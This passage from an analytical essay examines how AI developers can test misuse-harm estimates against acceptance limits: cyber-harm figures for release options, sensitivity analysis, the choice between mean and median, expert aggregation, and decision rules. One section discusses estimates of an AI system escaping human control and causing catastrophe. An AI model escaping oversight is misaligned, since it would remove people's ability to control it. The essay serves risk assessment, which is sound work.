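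If those weaker models are already public, Mythos Preview adds $18 billion in harm, or $3.6 billion at the bottom of the damage range, so it still fails against a $1 billion limit. If an equally capable model is already public, the added harm is close to zero and Mythos Preview passes. Step 7 should record that the verdict on the public API holds against that limit unless an equally capable model is already public.

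### Vetted access

Vetted access is the option that deserves more work, because the three more open options fail at every damage figure in the table. If vetted access passes, it is the most open option the developer can choose.

To meet the $1 billion limit, vetting must cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, but this target also depends on existing damage, ranging from 7.4% at the bottom of the damage range to 0.74% at the top. The published multipliers give an overall exposure of about 0.47%, which meets the limit across the whole range. However, Anterola and colleagues describe the multipliers as their own assumptions, unsupported by measurements or citations, and say the result is sensitive to calibration. They propose 1.5% as a target for auditors to check and do not claim that any existing scheme achieves it.

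Elsewhere, they say their structural conclusions are robust to reasonable variation in the assumptions. The table they cite for this varies only existing damage. That matters little for the public API, but for vetted access it leaves the least certain input untested.

At the central estimate, $1 billion is about 3.2 times $316 million, so the decision would change if all the multipliers were too low by that factor. If only one is wrong, the multiplier for phishing and common malware needs the smallest absolute increase to change the decision, from 0.1% to 2.7%. The multiplier for attacks on large firms needs the smallest proportional increase, from 0.9% to 4.7%. Nobody has published a plausible range for either, so step 4 can't be answered yet.

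Some of the other assumptions do not matter. Anterola and colleagues chose how to divide the $500 billion among the types of attack, and the true split could be very different. Under vetted access, attacks on large firms add the most harm per dollar of existing damage, so the worst possible split assigns all $500 billion to them. Even then, the added harm would be only $0.54 billion.

#### How one-at-a-time tests miss a flip

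Suppose that existing damage and the multipliers could each be twice their central values.

| Existing damage | Multipliers as published | Multipliers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.63 billion | $1.26 billion |

An analyst who doubles one input at a time gets $0.63 billion in each test and records that the verdict holds, but doubling both inputs together takes the harm over the limit. The more inputs there are, the less each has to rise to change the verdict. With a margin of 3.2, a single input must rise by a factor of 3.2, but two inputs rising together need a factor of only 1.8 each, three need 1.5 and four need 1.3. The verdict of a model that multiplies many uncertain inputs can therefore hold when each input is tested alone, yet change when several rise modestly together.

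When inputs are linked, their errors are more likely to occur together. For example, if criminals learn to buy verified accounts, more of them get through the checks and their misuse is probably harder to detect, which raises two parts of the multiplier at once. The types of attack are also linked, since passwords stolen by phishing can be used to start a ransomware attack, but Anterola and colleagues add up the types as if they were separate. The kind of Bayesian network Jackson and colleagues propose could represent these links.

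The structure of the calculation can matter as much as its numbers. It applies the higher AI-assisted success rates only to the extra attacks, but criminals who were already active would presumably use the AI model too. If their success rates rose to the same levels, the harm through vetted access would be $0.82 billion at the central damage figure, and the decision would change once existing damage exceeded about $608 billion. That threshold is within the published range, so the decision would then depend on the damage figure.

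Whether an error could change a verdict also depends on its direction. Anterola and colleagues note that AI agents working at machine speed could launch far more attacks than their model assumes. More attacks could make vetted access fail, but wouldn't change the verdict on the public API, which already fails. The model also ignores defence, which overstates the risk. Including defence could make the public API pass, and would strengthen the verdict that vetted access passes.

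#### Counting the draws

Testing combinations can go too far, because almost any verdict flips if the analyst sets every input to its worst value. It therefore helps to know how probable the bad combinations are. A simulation would estimate this, but Anterola and colleagues use a single figure for each input and leave the simulation for later work.

An invented simulation shows what the count would add. It assumes that existing damage follows a lognormal distribution, with the ends of the estimated range as its 5th and 95th percentiles, and that the published multipliers are the middle of a second, independent lognormal distribution.

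| Assumed error in the multipliers (5th to 95th percentile) | Draws above $1 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Up to threefold either way | 5% |
| Up to tenfold either way | 15% |

If the criterion applies to the 95th percentile, vetted access passes in the first row, barely passes in the second, and fails in the third. The lognormal curve puts the median of existing damage at $316 billion, below the published central estimate of $500 billion, so these percentages are if anything slightly low. Which row to use depends on how much is known about the multipliers, which is currently very little.

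Vetted access therefore passes only if vetting works about as well as assumed and the model gives existing criminals little extra success. The developer would gain less from spending its research budget on a better estimate of global cybercrime than on measuring how often false identities pass the checks, how often users get around the model's refusals, and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts.

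#### Theft of an internal model

Internal use looks safest in the table only because its multiplier is close to zero. Anterola and colleagues list theft of the model among the remaining risks but don't give it a probability. If thieves published the weights, the harm would presumably match the open-weights figure of $135.8 billion a year. An annual probability of 0.74%, or about 1 in 136, would bring the expected harm to $1 billion. To record internal use as passing, a developer should be able to argue that its own probability is lower than that. Vetted access carries the same risk on top of its $316 million in expected harm, so a probability of about 0.5% would bring its total to $1 billion.

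### When the limit covers a single incident

All of these verdicts come from comparing a yearly total with $1 billion. SB 53 applies that figure to a single incident, so testing against the legal limit would require different inputs.

Only two of the ten attack types that Anterola and colleagues model cause more than $1 billion in damage per success on average: disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and national-scale compromise ($10 billion). They estimate that public access would add one such success about every 380 years. It would also add about one successful attack through a software supplier every three years, at an average cost of $500 million. If one in ten of those exceeded $1 billion, public access would add an incident above the limit about once every 27 years.

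The verdict would then depend on how much the damage from supplier attacks varies, which the model does not include, and on how often society would accept such an incident, which SB 53 does not specify. It would also depend heavily on the success rates for the most sophisticated attacks. Setting those rates to zero would barely change the $67.9 billion, as Anterola and colleagues point out, but it would remove nearly all the risk that the model can measure in a test of single incidents.

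## Choosing between the median, the mean and an upper bound

When the limit lies inside the uncertainty range, the same estimate can pass or fail depending on whether the decision-maker compares the limit with the median, the mean or the 95th percentile, because these statistics measure different things.

| Statistic | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Is the true risk more likely than not to be below the limit? | How far above the limit the risk could be |
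| Mean | How much harm should the decision-maker expect, with each possibility weighted by its probability? | How uncertain the estimate is |
| 95th percentile | What level is the true risk 95% likely to be below? | How bad the other 5% is |

The median, the mean and an upper bound can be very far apart. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of adding no harm and a 49% chance of adding $10 trillion of harm a year. Its median added harm is zero, so it passes any limit on the median, but its mean is $4.9 trillion a year. The 95th percentile can also miss a disaster. If the chance of $10 trillion of harm falls to 4%, the 95th percentile is zero, but the mean is still $400 billion a year.

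### Working out the mean from a published range

Risk reports often give a median and a range but no mean. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, a reader can work out the mean in two steps:

σ = ln(P95 ÷ P5) ÷ 3.29

mean ÷ median = exp(σ² ÷ 2)

P5 and P95, the 5th and 95th percentiles, are the ends of the range, and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the harm. On that logarithmic scale, each of these percentiles lies 1.645σ from the median, so they are 3.29σ apart.

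The mean is higher than the median because multiplying and dividing by the same factor do not cancel out in an average. If the harm is equally likely to be a tenth of $100 billion or ten times $100 billion, the average is $505 billion.

Righetti's range for deaths with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, which gives a σ of 1.68 and a mean about four times the median. The mean of a lognormal distribution is always σ/2 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. Here that is 0.84 standard deviations, which puts the mean at about the 80th percentile.

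| Top ÷ bottom of the range | σ | Mean ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean lies | Share of the mean from values above P95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 64th | 17% |
| 100 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76th | 40% |
| 250 | 1.68 | 4.1 | 80th | 51% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 9.1 | 85th | 68% |
| 10,000 | 2.80 | 50 | 92nd | 88% |

For a tenfold range, the choice between median and mean makes little difference unless the estimate is very close to the limit. For a thousandfold range, the choice matters about as much as a tenfold error in the estimate. Once the range is wider than about 50,000-fold, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile, so a limit on the mean is stricter than the same limit on the 95th percentile.

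### How the choice changes the verdict on epidemics

At $8.75 million per death, a limit of $100 billion a year equals about 11,400 deaths a year. The next table compares that limit with the added deaths in Righetti's estimate and in his reviewers' estimate. The medians are published figures, and the means are calculated from the published medians and ranges, assuming each distribution is lognormal.

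| Estimate | Deaths without AI | Deaths with AI | Added deaths | Added harm | Against $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, medians | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 | $105 billion | Just above |
| Reviewers, medians | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | $53 billion | Below |
| Righetti, means | 8,000 | 58,000 | 50,000 | $435 billion | Above |
| Reviewers, means | 14,000 | 45,000 | 31,000 | $270 billion | Above |

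The author's and reviewers' median estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit, but their means are both well above it. If the limit is $200 billion, the more natural reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions", both medians are below it and both means are above it.

The value placed on a death still matters. At $3 million per death, the added harm based on the reviewers' mean estimates is $93 billion, which is under $100 billion, while the figure based on Righetti's is $149 billion.

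Multiplying the means of the two inputs gives a similar result. This works if the inputs are independent, because the mean of their product is then the product of their means. Righetti's range for the annual probability of an epidemic implies a mean of 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it. His range for deaths per epidemic, 100,000 to 10 million, implies a mean of about 2.7 million. Multiplying each probability by this figure gives roughly 9,000 deaths a year without AI and 70,000 with it, a difference of about 60,000.

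His dollar range gives a lower mean ($270 billion) because it is narrower than the range for deaths. It stops at $1 trillion, but in his conclusion he pairs it with a range that reaches 250,000 deaths, which would cost $2.2 trillion. He seems to have rounded the dollar figures to the nearest power of ten.

#### Why medians do not subtract

Finding the added harm by subtraction works for means but not, in general, for medians. Take an invented case with three equally likely possibilities.

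| | Deaths without AI | Deaths with AI | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Second possibility | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Third possibility | 90 | 120 | 30 |
| Mean | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Median | 20 | 100 | 30 |

Subtracting the means correctly gives the mean number of added deaths, 80 − 40 = 40. Subtracting the medians gives 100 − 20 = 80, but the median number of added deaths is 30. The two medians can come from the same possibility, as they do here, and AI may add an unusual amount of harm in that possibility.

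The error from subtracting the medians is probably small in Righetti's figures, because most of his uncertain factors are the same with and without AI. If AI multiplied the deaths by seven in every simulation, subtracting the medians would cause no error.

The reviewers' figures are harder to defend because each published percentile is a separate median across the group. The three numbers may therefore come from three different people, and together they may not describe a distribution that any reviewer believes.

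The subject-matter experts' published median is 5,000 deaths a year without AI [range 58–237,000] and 7,000 with it [500–550,000]. The median and both ends of the range are higher with AI, but the top of the range is only 1,100 times the bottom, compared with about 4,000 times without AI. The formula therefore gives a mean of 122,000 deaths without AI and 67,000 with it, so AI would appear to save 55,000 lives a year. Fitting the curve to the two ends of each range and ignoring the medians instead gives an increase of 69,000 deaths a year.

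Neither number deserves any weight. The same alternative fit gives 70,000 added deaths for Righetti and 47,000 for all the reviewers together, so the conclusion that the harm exceeds $100 billion in both cases doesn't depend on the choice of fit. A better method would be to calculate the added harm for every reviewer in every simulation and then average the results.

### The argument for the mean

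The decision analyst Ronald Howard made the standard case for the mean in *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988). Suppose an analyst thinks that the annual chance of an epidemic after a release is either 0.1% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely. The chance of an epidemic next year is then:

(½ × 0.1%) + (½ × 10%) = 5.05%

If an analyst thinks annual risks of 0.1% and 10% are equally likely, the probability of the event in the coming year is their mean, 5.05%. For a decision that concerns only that year, this is equivalent to being sure that the risk is 5.05%. An insurer that charged for a 1% risk, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would expect to pay out about five times what it collected.

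The spread does matter when the same unknown rate applies repeatedly. Over ten years, a known risk of 5.05% a year gives a 40% chance of at least one epidemic. The uncertain risk gives 33%, because there is a 50% chance that the rate is 0.1% a year, which adds up to only about 1% over ten years. The spread also matters if the developer can learn more before deciding.

The same argument applies to amounts of harm as well as probabilities. If a decision-maker considers each additional death equally bad, an option's expected harm is proportional to its expected deaths, and the best option is the one whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm by the most. Decision theorists call this maximising *expected utility*, where utility measures how good or bad an outcome is.

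Some people think a million deaths in one epidemic are worse than a million deaths in separate accidents. They can give large epidemics extra weight before averaging. This makes the result more sensitive to extreme outcomes than the ordinary mean, so they have even less reason to use the median. Expected utility supports using the median only when it leads to the same choice as the mean.

That argument is about choosing between options, though, and an acceptance criterion is a fixed limit. Comparing mean harm with the limit makes most sense if whoever set the limit based it on how much the benefits of release are worth. If the limit is meant to ensure that a very bad level of risk is unlikely, the relevant comparison is with a percentile, because the mean doesn't show how likely that level is.

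Nuclear regulation provides a precedent for using the mean. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted mean estimates for comparison with its numerical objectives. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, on changes to existing plants, also compares mean values with guidelines for how often a reactor core may be damaged. The commission expects analysts to examine the uncertainty as well as the mean, and it reviews a proposed change more closely as the figures approach the guidelines.

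This precedent shows that a regulator can use the mean for rare disasters with wide uncertainty. It is weaker support for using the mean with misuse estimates, because engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, while Righetti had almost no cases to count when he estimated how many people would want to start an epidemic.

### The objection that the mean depends on the tail

The main objection to the mean is that it depends heavily on the part of the distribution that analysts know least about. For a 250-fold lognormal range, about half of the mean comes from values above the 95th percentile. These values lie outside the published range, and the analyst may never have thought about them individually. Their size follows from the assumption that the distribution is lognormal.

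Deaths per epidemic are a good example. Righetti compared several sources, most of which rely on past epidemics. Apart from one that covers only twentieth-century influenza pandemics, most put the average at between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

The evidence also conflicts most about the largest epidemics, which affect the mean most. The forecasters in his comparison, especially the subject-matter experts, thought that human-caused epidemics of more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data imply. Someone who trusts the historical data and someone who trusts the experts could therefore agree on the median but have very different means.

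The objection weakens the exact figure more than the verdict. Suppose a sceptic counts everything above the 95th percentile as causing no harm, both with and without AI. On the lognormal assumption, the average added deaths fall from 50,000 to about 24,000 for Righetti and from 31,000 to about 13,500 for the reviewers. Both are still above the 11,400 deaths that correspond to $100 billion, though the reviewers' figure only just is.

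The median also depends on guesswork. If Righetti has overestimated the share of people willing to attack by a factor of ten, his median and mean are too high by about the same factor. The mean is more sensitive than the median only to errors in the width of the range. If the true range were 1,000-fold instead of 250-fold, the mean would be nine times the median instead of four times.

A range that is too narrow therefore gives a mean that is too low, so a developer facing a limit on the mean has a reason to report a narrow range. The ranges that Murray and colleagues obtained from simulated experts in their cyber models are probably too narrow.

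A reasonable test is to recalculate the mean with the tail cut off, and then with a wider range. If either change alters the decision, the report should state which assumption about extreme outcomes the decision relies on.

### The dispute over *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates entered in a prize competition run by the philanthropic Future Fund, shows how much the choice of average can change an estimate of a different AI risk. Bates's headline estimate of the chance that an AI system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe was 1.6%. The Future Fund's own estimate was 15%.

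Bates used a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which the catastrophe requires six steps. He asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the ones before it. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six answers, one picked at random for each step. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%. Their geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, was 1.6%.

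Bates argued that most forecasters had overlooked the effect of multiplying uncertain probabilities. One very low probability pulls the whole product down, and no high one can make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. He concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

That conclusion describes the median of his simulations, and it follows from his data if the model is right. Critics objected to the 1.6%. By his own account, about 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50% or more. Those worlds alone contribute at least this much to the overall chance of catastrophe:

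5% × 50% = 2.5%

So the overall chance has to be higher than 1.6%, even if the risk in every other world is zero.

The ordinary average of the simulated risks is about 9.7%. Taking the ordinary average of the answers at each step, and then multiplying the six averages, also gives about 9.7%. The two agree because the simulation draws each step independently, so the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Adding uncertainty about each step therefore did nothing to the mean. The fall from 9.7% to 1.6% comes entirely from the switch to a geometric mean. (The 18.7% is higher than 9.7% because Bates had averaged the answers at each step as odds.)

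Bates took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. The essay explains it with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a coin toss decides whether the universe contains 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but seeing none would be no surprise, because there was a 50% chance that none existed.

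The mean is the wrong statistic in that example because the question is whether there are any aliens at all. A developer deciding on a release instead needs to know how much harm to expect, and a small chance of enormous harm counts towards that.

The essay's better argument is that an average can hide the need for different plans in different worlds. Bates compares this to a shop that orders trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person. He suggests that society might give up much of the economic value of AI to prevent a catastrophe in a high-risk world, but in a low-risk world might rely mostly on countries' good behaviour and respond if something went wrong. He therefore wants more research into which world we live in.

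That is good advice for anyone who can find out which possible world they are in before acting. But a developer that has to choose now must pick one release condition for all the worlds it considers possible, and the mean is the harm each choice would cause on average across them. Bates concedes that 1.6% may not be the right figure for betting, and says he cares more about the distribution than about any single number.

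Bates's simulation also mixes answers from different people as if they were unrelated, which affects every statistic. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is likely to be pessimistic about others, and Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Keeping each person's answers together would probably produce more very high and very low risks, and raise the mean above 9.7%. When he asked respondents directly for the overall risk, the average answer was 23.2%.

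Misuse estimates have the same problem. A long chain of uncertain steps produces a low median, and a developer could present that median as the risk. The median would accurately summarize one aspect of the estimate, but it would understate the expected harm by a factor of four or more for ranges as wide as Righetti's.

### Upper bounds

A decision-maker who wants to guard against underestimating the risk can compare a high percentile of the estimate with the limit. If the 95th percentile is below the limit, the analyst puts the probability that the true risk exceeds the limit at no more than 5%. This makes sense when underestimating the risk is much worse than overestimating it, as with open weights, which nobody can recall after release.

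The protection this gives depends on the width of the range. For a hundredfold lognormal range, a limit on the 95th percentile requires the median to be below a tenth of the limit, while a limit on the mean requires it to be below about two-fifths. For a tenfold range, these fractions rise to about a third and about four-fifths.

#### Cautious assumptions compound

Analysts sometimes build an upper bound by multiplying cautious values for every factor, which gives a much more extreme figure than they probably intend. For example, multiplying the 95th percentiles of three independent factors, one with a tenfold range and two with hundredfold ranges, gives the 99.7th percentile of their product.

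The effect grows with the number of factors. With six equally uncertain and independent factors, the result has about a 1 in 36,000 chance of being too low. An analyst who splits one factor into two therefore makes the bound more cautious without learning anything about the risk.

Readers can't tell how cautious the final number is, and bounds built from different numbers of factors aren't comparable. Analysts can solve both problems by running the simulation with the full distribution of every factor and choosing one percentile of the final result.

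#### Comparing options

Ranking options by their upper bounds can give a poor ordering even when the bounds are calculated correctly. The next table compares two hypothetical ways of releasing a model. The first uses a new safeguard that few people have tested, so its risk estimate spans a factor of 100. The second uses a familiar safeguard, and its estimate spans a factor of 10.

| Release option | Median harm per year | Mean | 95th percentile |
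|---|---|---|---|
| New safeguard | $30 million | $80 million | $300 million |
| Familiar safeguard | $80 million | $102 million | $253 million |

The new safeguard has the lower expected harm, but the familiar one has the lower 95th percentile. A developer that always chose the lowest upper bound would keep the familiar safeguard and accept about $22 million more in expected harm each year. It might do so deliberately, to avoid a very bad surprise, or without noticing, because nobody had paid to test the new safeguard.

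Upper bounds, like medians, can't simply be subtracted. The 95th percentile with AI minus the 95th percentile without it is generally not the 95th percentile of the added harm. Upper bounds can't simply be added either. If ten models carry independent risks, the sum of their 95th percentiles is usually far above the 95th percentile of their combined harm. Means do add, so an industry-wide limit is much easier to divide between developers if it applies to the mean.

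An upper bound is also the wrong figure to compare with an average benefit. A developer that compares the 95th percentile of the harm with the mean benefit builds a preference for withholding into the calculation. That preference may be justified, but it should be an explicit choice.

### Combining the estimates of several experts

Most misuse estimates rely on several people's judgements, so somebody also has to decide how to combine them. This decision is separate from choosing which statistic of the final distribution to compare with the limit.

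*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute survey that Righetti compared with his own estimate, uses the median. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

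The difference is 1.2 percentage points, though subtracting medians is only approximate here too. At Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is 30,000 added deaths or about $260 billion a year, which is above the $100 billion limit. The increase would stay below the limit only if the average epidemic killed fewer than about 950,000 people.

Two other common methods are the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) and the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the second, the analyst converts each expert's probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. The next table shows the results of all three methods for an invented panel of five experts.

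| Answers | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 10% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.40% |
| The same, but the highest answer is 30% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.52% |
| The same as the first row, but the lowest answer is 0.0001% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.13% |

The median stays the same if the highest estimate rises or the lowest falls. When estimates span orders of magnitude, the arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, while one very confident optimist can greatly lower the geometric mean. If one expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others say.

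The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them has the correct model and nobody knows which, each expert's estimate describes one possible state of the world, and the arithmetic mean gives the overall probability. If they all have roughly the same evidence but make random errors in interpreting it, some guessing too high and others too low by similar factors, those errors cancel out in the geometric mean.

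Defenders of the geometric mean also say that it has scored best on past forecasting questions. That is relevant evidence, but few of those questions involve annual probabilities well below 1%, and it takes a very large number of such low-probability questions to show which method is better.

The dispute over *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* comes partly from treating combining forecasts and summarizing the resulting distribution as the same task. A geometric mean may be a good way to combine 42 people's forecasts of the same risk, but once an analyst has a single distribution of possible risks, the argument for the ordinary mean applies. Bates used the geometric mean for both tasks.

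The survey forecasts that Righetti consulted when setting his parameters show why analysts shouldn't apply any of these methods mechanically. Forecasts of how many science graduates would try to start an epidemic each year ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. An arithmetic mean of answers spread over four orders of magnitude would depend mostly on the highest one. Righetti thought some of the answers were unreasonably high and suspected that people had misread the question, so he treated the survey as an upper bound and gave other evidence more weight.

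Answers to another question, whether a suitable virus is already known, fell into two groups. When the groups are similar in size, the median lies in the larger one, and one person changing their mind can move it to the other. The arithmetic mean falls between the groups, where hardly anyone's estimate lies, but it represents the uncertainty better if either group might be right.

The arithmetic mean can be lower than the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that reports the median of four AI models' forecasts. In September 2026, the median probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6%. The lowest forecast was 1.5% and the highest was 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two add up to 12% and the arithmetic mean of all four is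 5.25%. The mean is lower because the lowest forecast is further from the median than the highest is.

Experts sometimes agree more after they see new evidence, which makes the method of combining their estimates less important. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the range of biological risk forecasts narrowed notably after a trial of how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. The respondents had seen both the trial results and each other's forecasts, so some of the agreement may reflect social influence. If so, the narrower range is a poor reason to reduce a safety margin, and any mean calculated from it would also be too low.

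An analyst can avoid much of this by keeping each expert's distribution intact, calculating the mean added harm from each one, and publishing those means with the combined figure. A decision-maker can then see whether the estimate exceeds the limit for most experts or only for one or two.

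## Deciding when the range still straddles the criterion

A developer can write a precise criterion, test for decision flips and choose a statistic, and still find that the limit falls inside the range of estimates. It then needs a rule for choosing without knowing the true risk. Decision theorists have proposed several rules, and they lead to different choices even in a very small problem.

Take an invented model that would cause $1 billion, $10 billion or $500 billion of harm a year if the developer released it publicly. The developer gives these cases weights of 30%, 60% and 10%. Vetted access would cause a tenth of the harm, and internal use would cause none. The benefits are $60 billion a year with public access, $40 billion with vetted access and $5 billion with internal use. Subtracting the harm from the benefits gives the net benefit. For vetted access in the high-harm case, that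 is:

$40 billion − (10% × $500 billion) = −$10 billion

| Access | Low harm (30%) | Medium harm (60%) | High harm (10%) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | $59 billion | $50 billion | −$440 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Vetted | $39.9 billion | $39 billion | −$10 billion | $34.4 billion |
| Internal | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

### What the common rules recommend

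A developer that plans on the median treats the medium-harm case as certain. Public release is best in that case, so this developer releases the model and accepts a 10% chance of losing $440 billion.

*Expected value* counts every case in proportion to its weight, which extends the argument for the mean from harm to benefits. For public release, in billions:

(0.3 × 59) + (0.6 × 50) − (0.1 × 440) = 3.7

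Vetted access wins easily, with $34.4 billion. The weights don't have to be exact for this result. Let p be the chance of the high-harm case, and keep the medium case twice as likely as the low one. The expected net benefits, again in billions, are then:

- public: 53 − 493p
- vetted: 39.3 − 49.3p
- internal: 5

Vetted access has the highest figure for any p between 3.1% and 70%.

Under *maximin*, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945, the developer chooses the option whose worst result is best. The worst results here are −$440 billion, −$10 billion and $5 billion, so the developer keeps the model internal. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, illustrates how cautious the rule is with a choice between sealed envelopes. One holds either $201 or $202, and another holds one of six amounts from $2 to $500 million. A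 person following maximin takes the first, because $201 is more than $2. Sniedovich warns that the rule can lead to "exceedingly costly solutions" through over-protection.

Under *minimax regret*, the developer picks the option whose largest regret across the possible cases is smallest. An option's regret in a given case is the gap between its result and the best result available in that case.

| Access | Regret, low harm | Regret, medium harm | Regret, high harm | Largest regret |
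|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 | 0 | $445 billion | $445 billion |
| Vetted | $19.1 billion | $11 billion | $15 billion | $19.1 billion |
| Internal | $54 billion | $45 billion | 0 | $54 billion |

The developer therefore chooses vetted access, which is close to the best option in all three cases, though not the best in any of them. Two other classical rules give the same answer. Laplace's rule treats all the cases as equally likely, which gives vetted access an average of $23 billion. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst results, and a more pessimistic decision-maker puts more weight on the worst. Vetted access comes out best when that weight is anywhere from about 4% to 70%.

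Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities. Their recommendations would be the same if the high-harm case had a one-in-a-million chance, but both would switch to public release if the analyst left that case off the list. Whoever draws up the list therefore has a lot of influence over the result, and with misuse estimates it is rarely obvious which case should be the worst one included. A lognormal distribution has no maximum, so maximin would rule out any option exposed to a risk modeled that way.

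Adding an option that nobody wants can also change which choice minimax regret recommends. Suppose an adviser adds an emergency defence programme that gains $50 billion in the high-harm case and loses $100 billion in the other two. Its largest regret is $159 billion, so the developer rejects it. But the best result in the high-harm case is now $50 billion, which raises the largest regret of vetted access to $60 billion. The largest regret of internal use stays at $54 billion, so internal use becomes the recommended choice.

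The statistician Leonard Savage, whose work on regret dates from around 1950, described several faults of the rule himself. According to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), these include its excessive sensitivity to unlikely disasters and how easily members of a group can manipulate the result by lying about their expectations.

### Capping the exceedance probability

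None of those rules uses an acceptance criterion. Suppose the developer also has one, a limit of $20 billion of harm a year, and allows at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This is the same as requiring the 95th percentile to be below the limit.

Public release and vetted access each exceed the $20 billion limit only in the high-harm case, where vetted access causes $50 billion of harm. Each therefore has a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. Both fail the criterion, so the developer keeps the model internal. If the developer allowed a 15% chance, both would pass, and it might choose public release for its larger benefits.

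The two options rate the same under the rule because it counts only how often harm exceeds the limit, not by how much. Vetting prevents $450 billion of harm in the high-harm case, but this doesn't improve its rating.

The rule can even favor the option with the greater expected harm. One option might have a 4% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm and another a 6% chance of causing $21 billion, with no harm otherwise. Only the first passes a 5% cap, although its expected harm is $200 billion and the second's is $1.3 billion.

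A developer can fix much of this by setting several limits. It might allow a 15% chance of more than $20 billion and a 1% chance of more than $100 billion. Vetted access would meet both limits, but public release would fail the stricter one. The Dutch nuclear limit on large accidents works in a similar way.

### Robust satisficing

Some theorists think probabilities are the wrong starting point when nobody has the evidence to support them. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) give the example of a student choosing a college. The student can score each college on everything that matters, but the scores are guesses, and so are any probabilities attached to them. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the student decide what would be good enough, then choose the college that would stay good enough under the largest errors in those guesses, rather than the one with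 the highest total score. They call this *robust satisficing*, where satisficing means aiming for an adequate result. Its mathematical version is *info-gap decision theory*.

To apply the method to the access example, start from the medium estimate of $10 billion and choose a minimum acceptable net benefit. With a minimum of $20 billion, vetted access is good enough as long as:

$40 billion − (10% × harm under public release) ≥ $20 billion

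That holds until harm under public release reaches $200 billion, or 20 times the estimate.

| Net benefit required | Harm that public access can tolerate | Harm that vetted access can tolerate | Internal use | Most robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 billion | $400 billion | Always good enough | Internal |
| $20 billion | $40 billion | $200 billion | Never good enough | Vetted |
| $40 billion | $20 billion | None | Never good enough | Public |

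Each tolerable harm is a yearly total that public release would cause. The most robust choice depends on the result the developer needs, which Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, considers a strength. He describes an "innovation dilemma" between a modest, well-understood option and a promising but much more uncertain one. He advises keeping the modest option if it reliably meets the need, and otherwise considering a change. Someone at the developer therefore has to say how much benefit is enough, and a commercial team and a safety team may give very different answers.

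Ben-Haim also argues that robust choices are often good bets even though the method uses no probabilities. He cites evidence of such choices in foraging animals and financial markets, where competition would remove those who bet badly. That evidence transfers poorly to misuse risk because animals and traders make the same kind of choice many times, whereas a developer might face a potentially catastrophic release decision only once.

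The main objection to info-gap analysis is that it searches outward from one estimate and stops at the nearest failure. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, argues that such a local test is unsuitable when the estimate is poor and the space of possibilities is vast, which are the conditions the method is meant for. In the access example, vetted access can withstand a 20-fold error, but the developer gives a 10% chance to the high-harm case, which is 50 times the estimate. When the range of a misuse estimate spans two or three orders of magnitude, robustness to a 20-fold error may not cover the cases that matter.

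Sniedovich had earlier disputed the claim that info-gap theory is new, proving that its standard model is a form of maximin. The decision-maker chooses an option and the size of the error to guard against, then assumes the worst value within that error. The score is the size of the error if the result is still good enough, and zero if it isn't. The method may still be useful, but the proof undermines the idea that it avoids worst-case reasoning. It only limits that reasoning to values near the estimate.

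### Robust decision making

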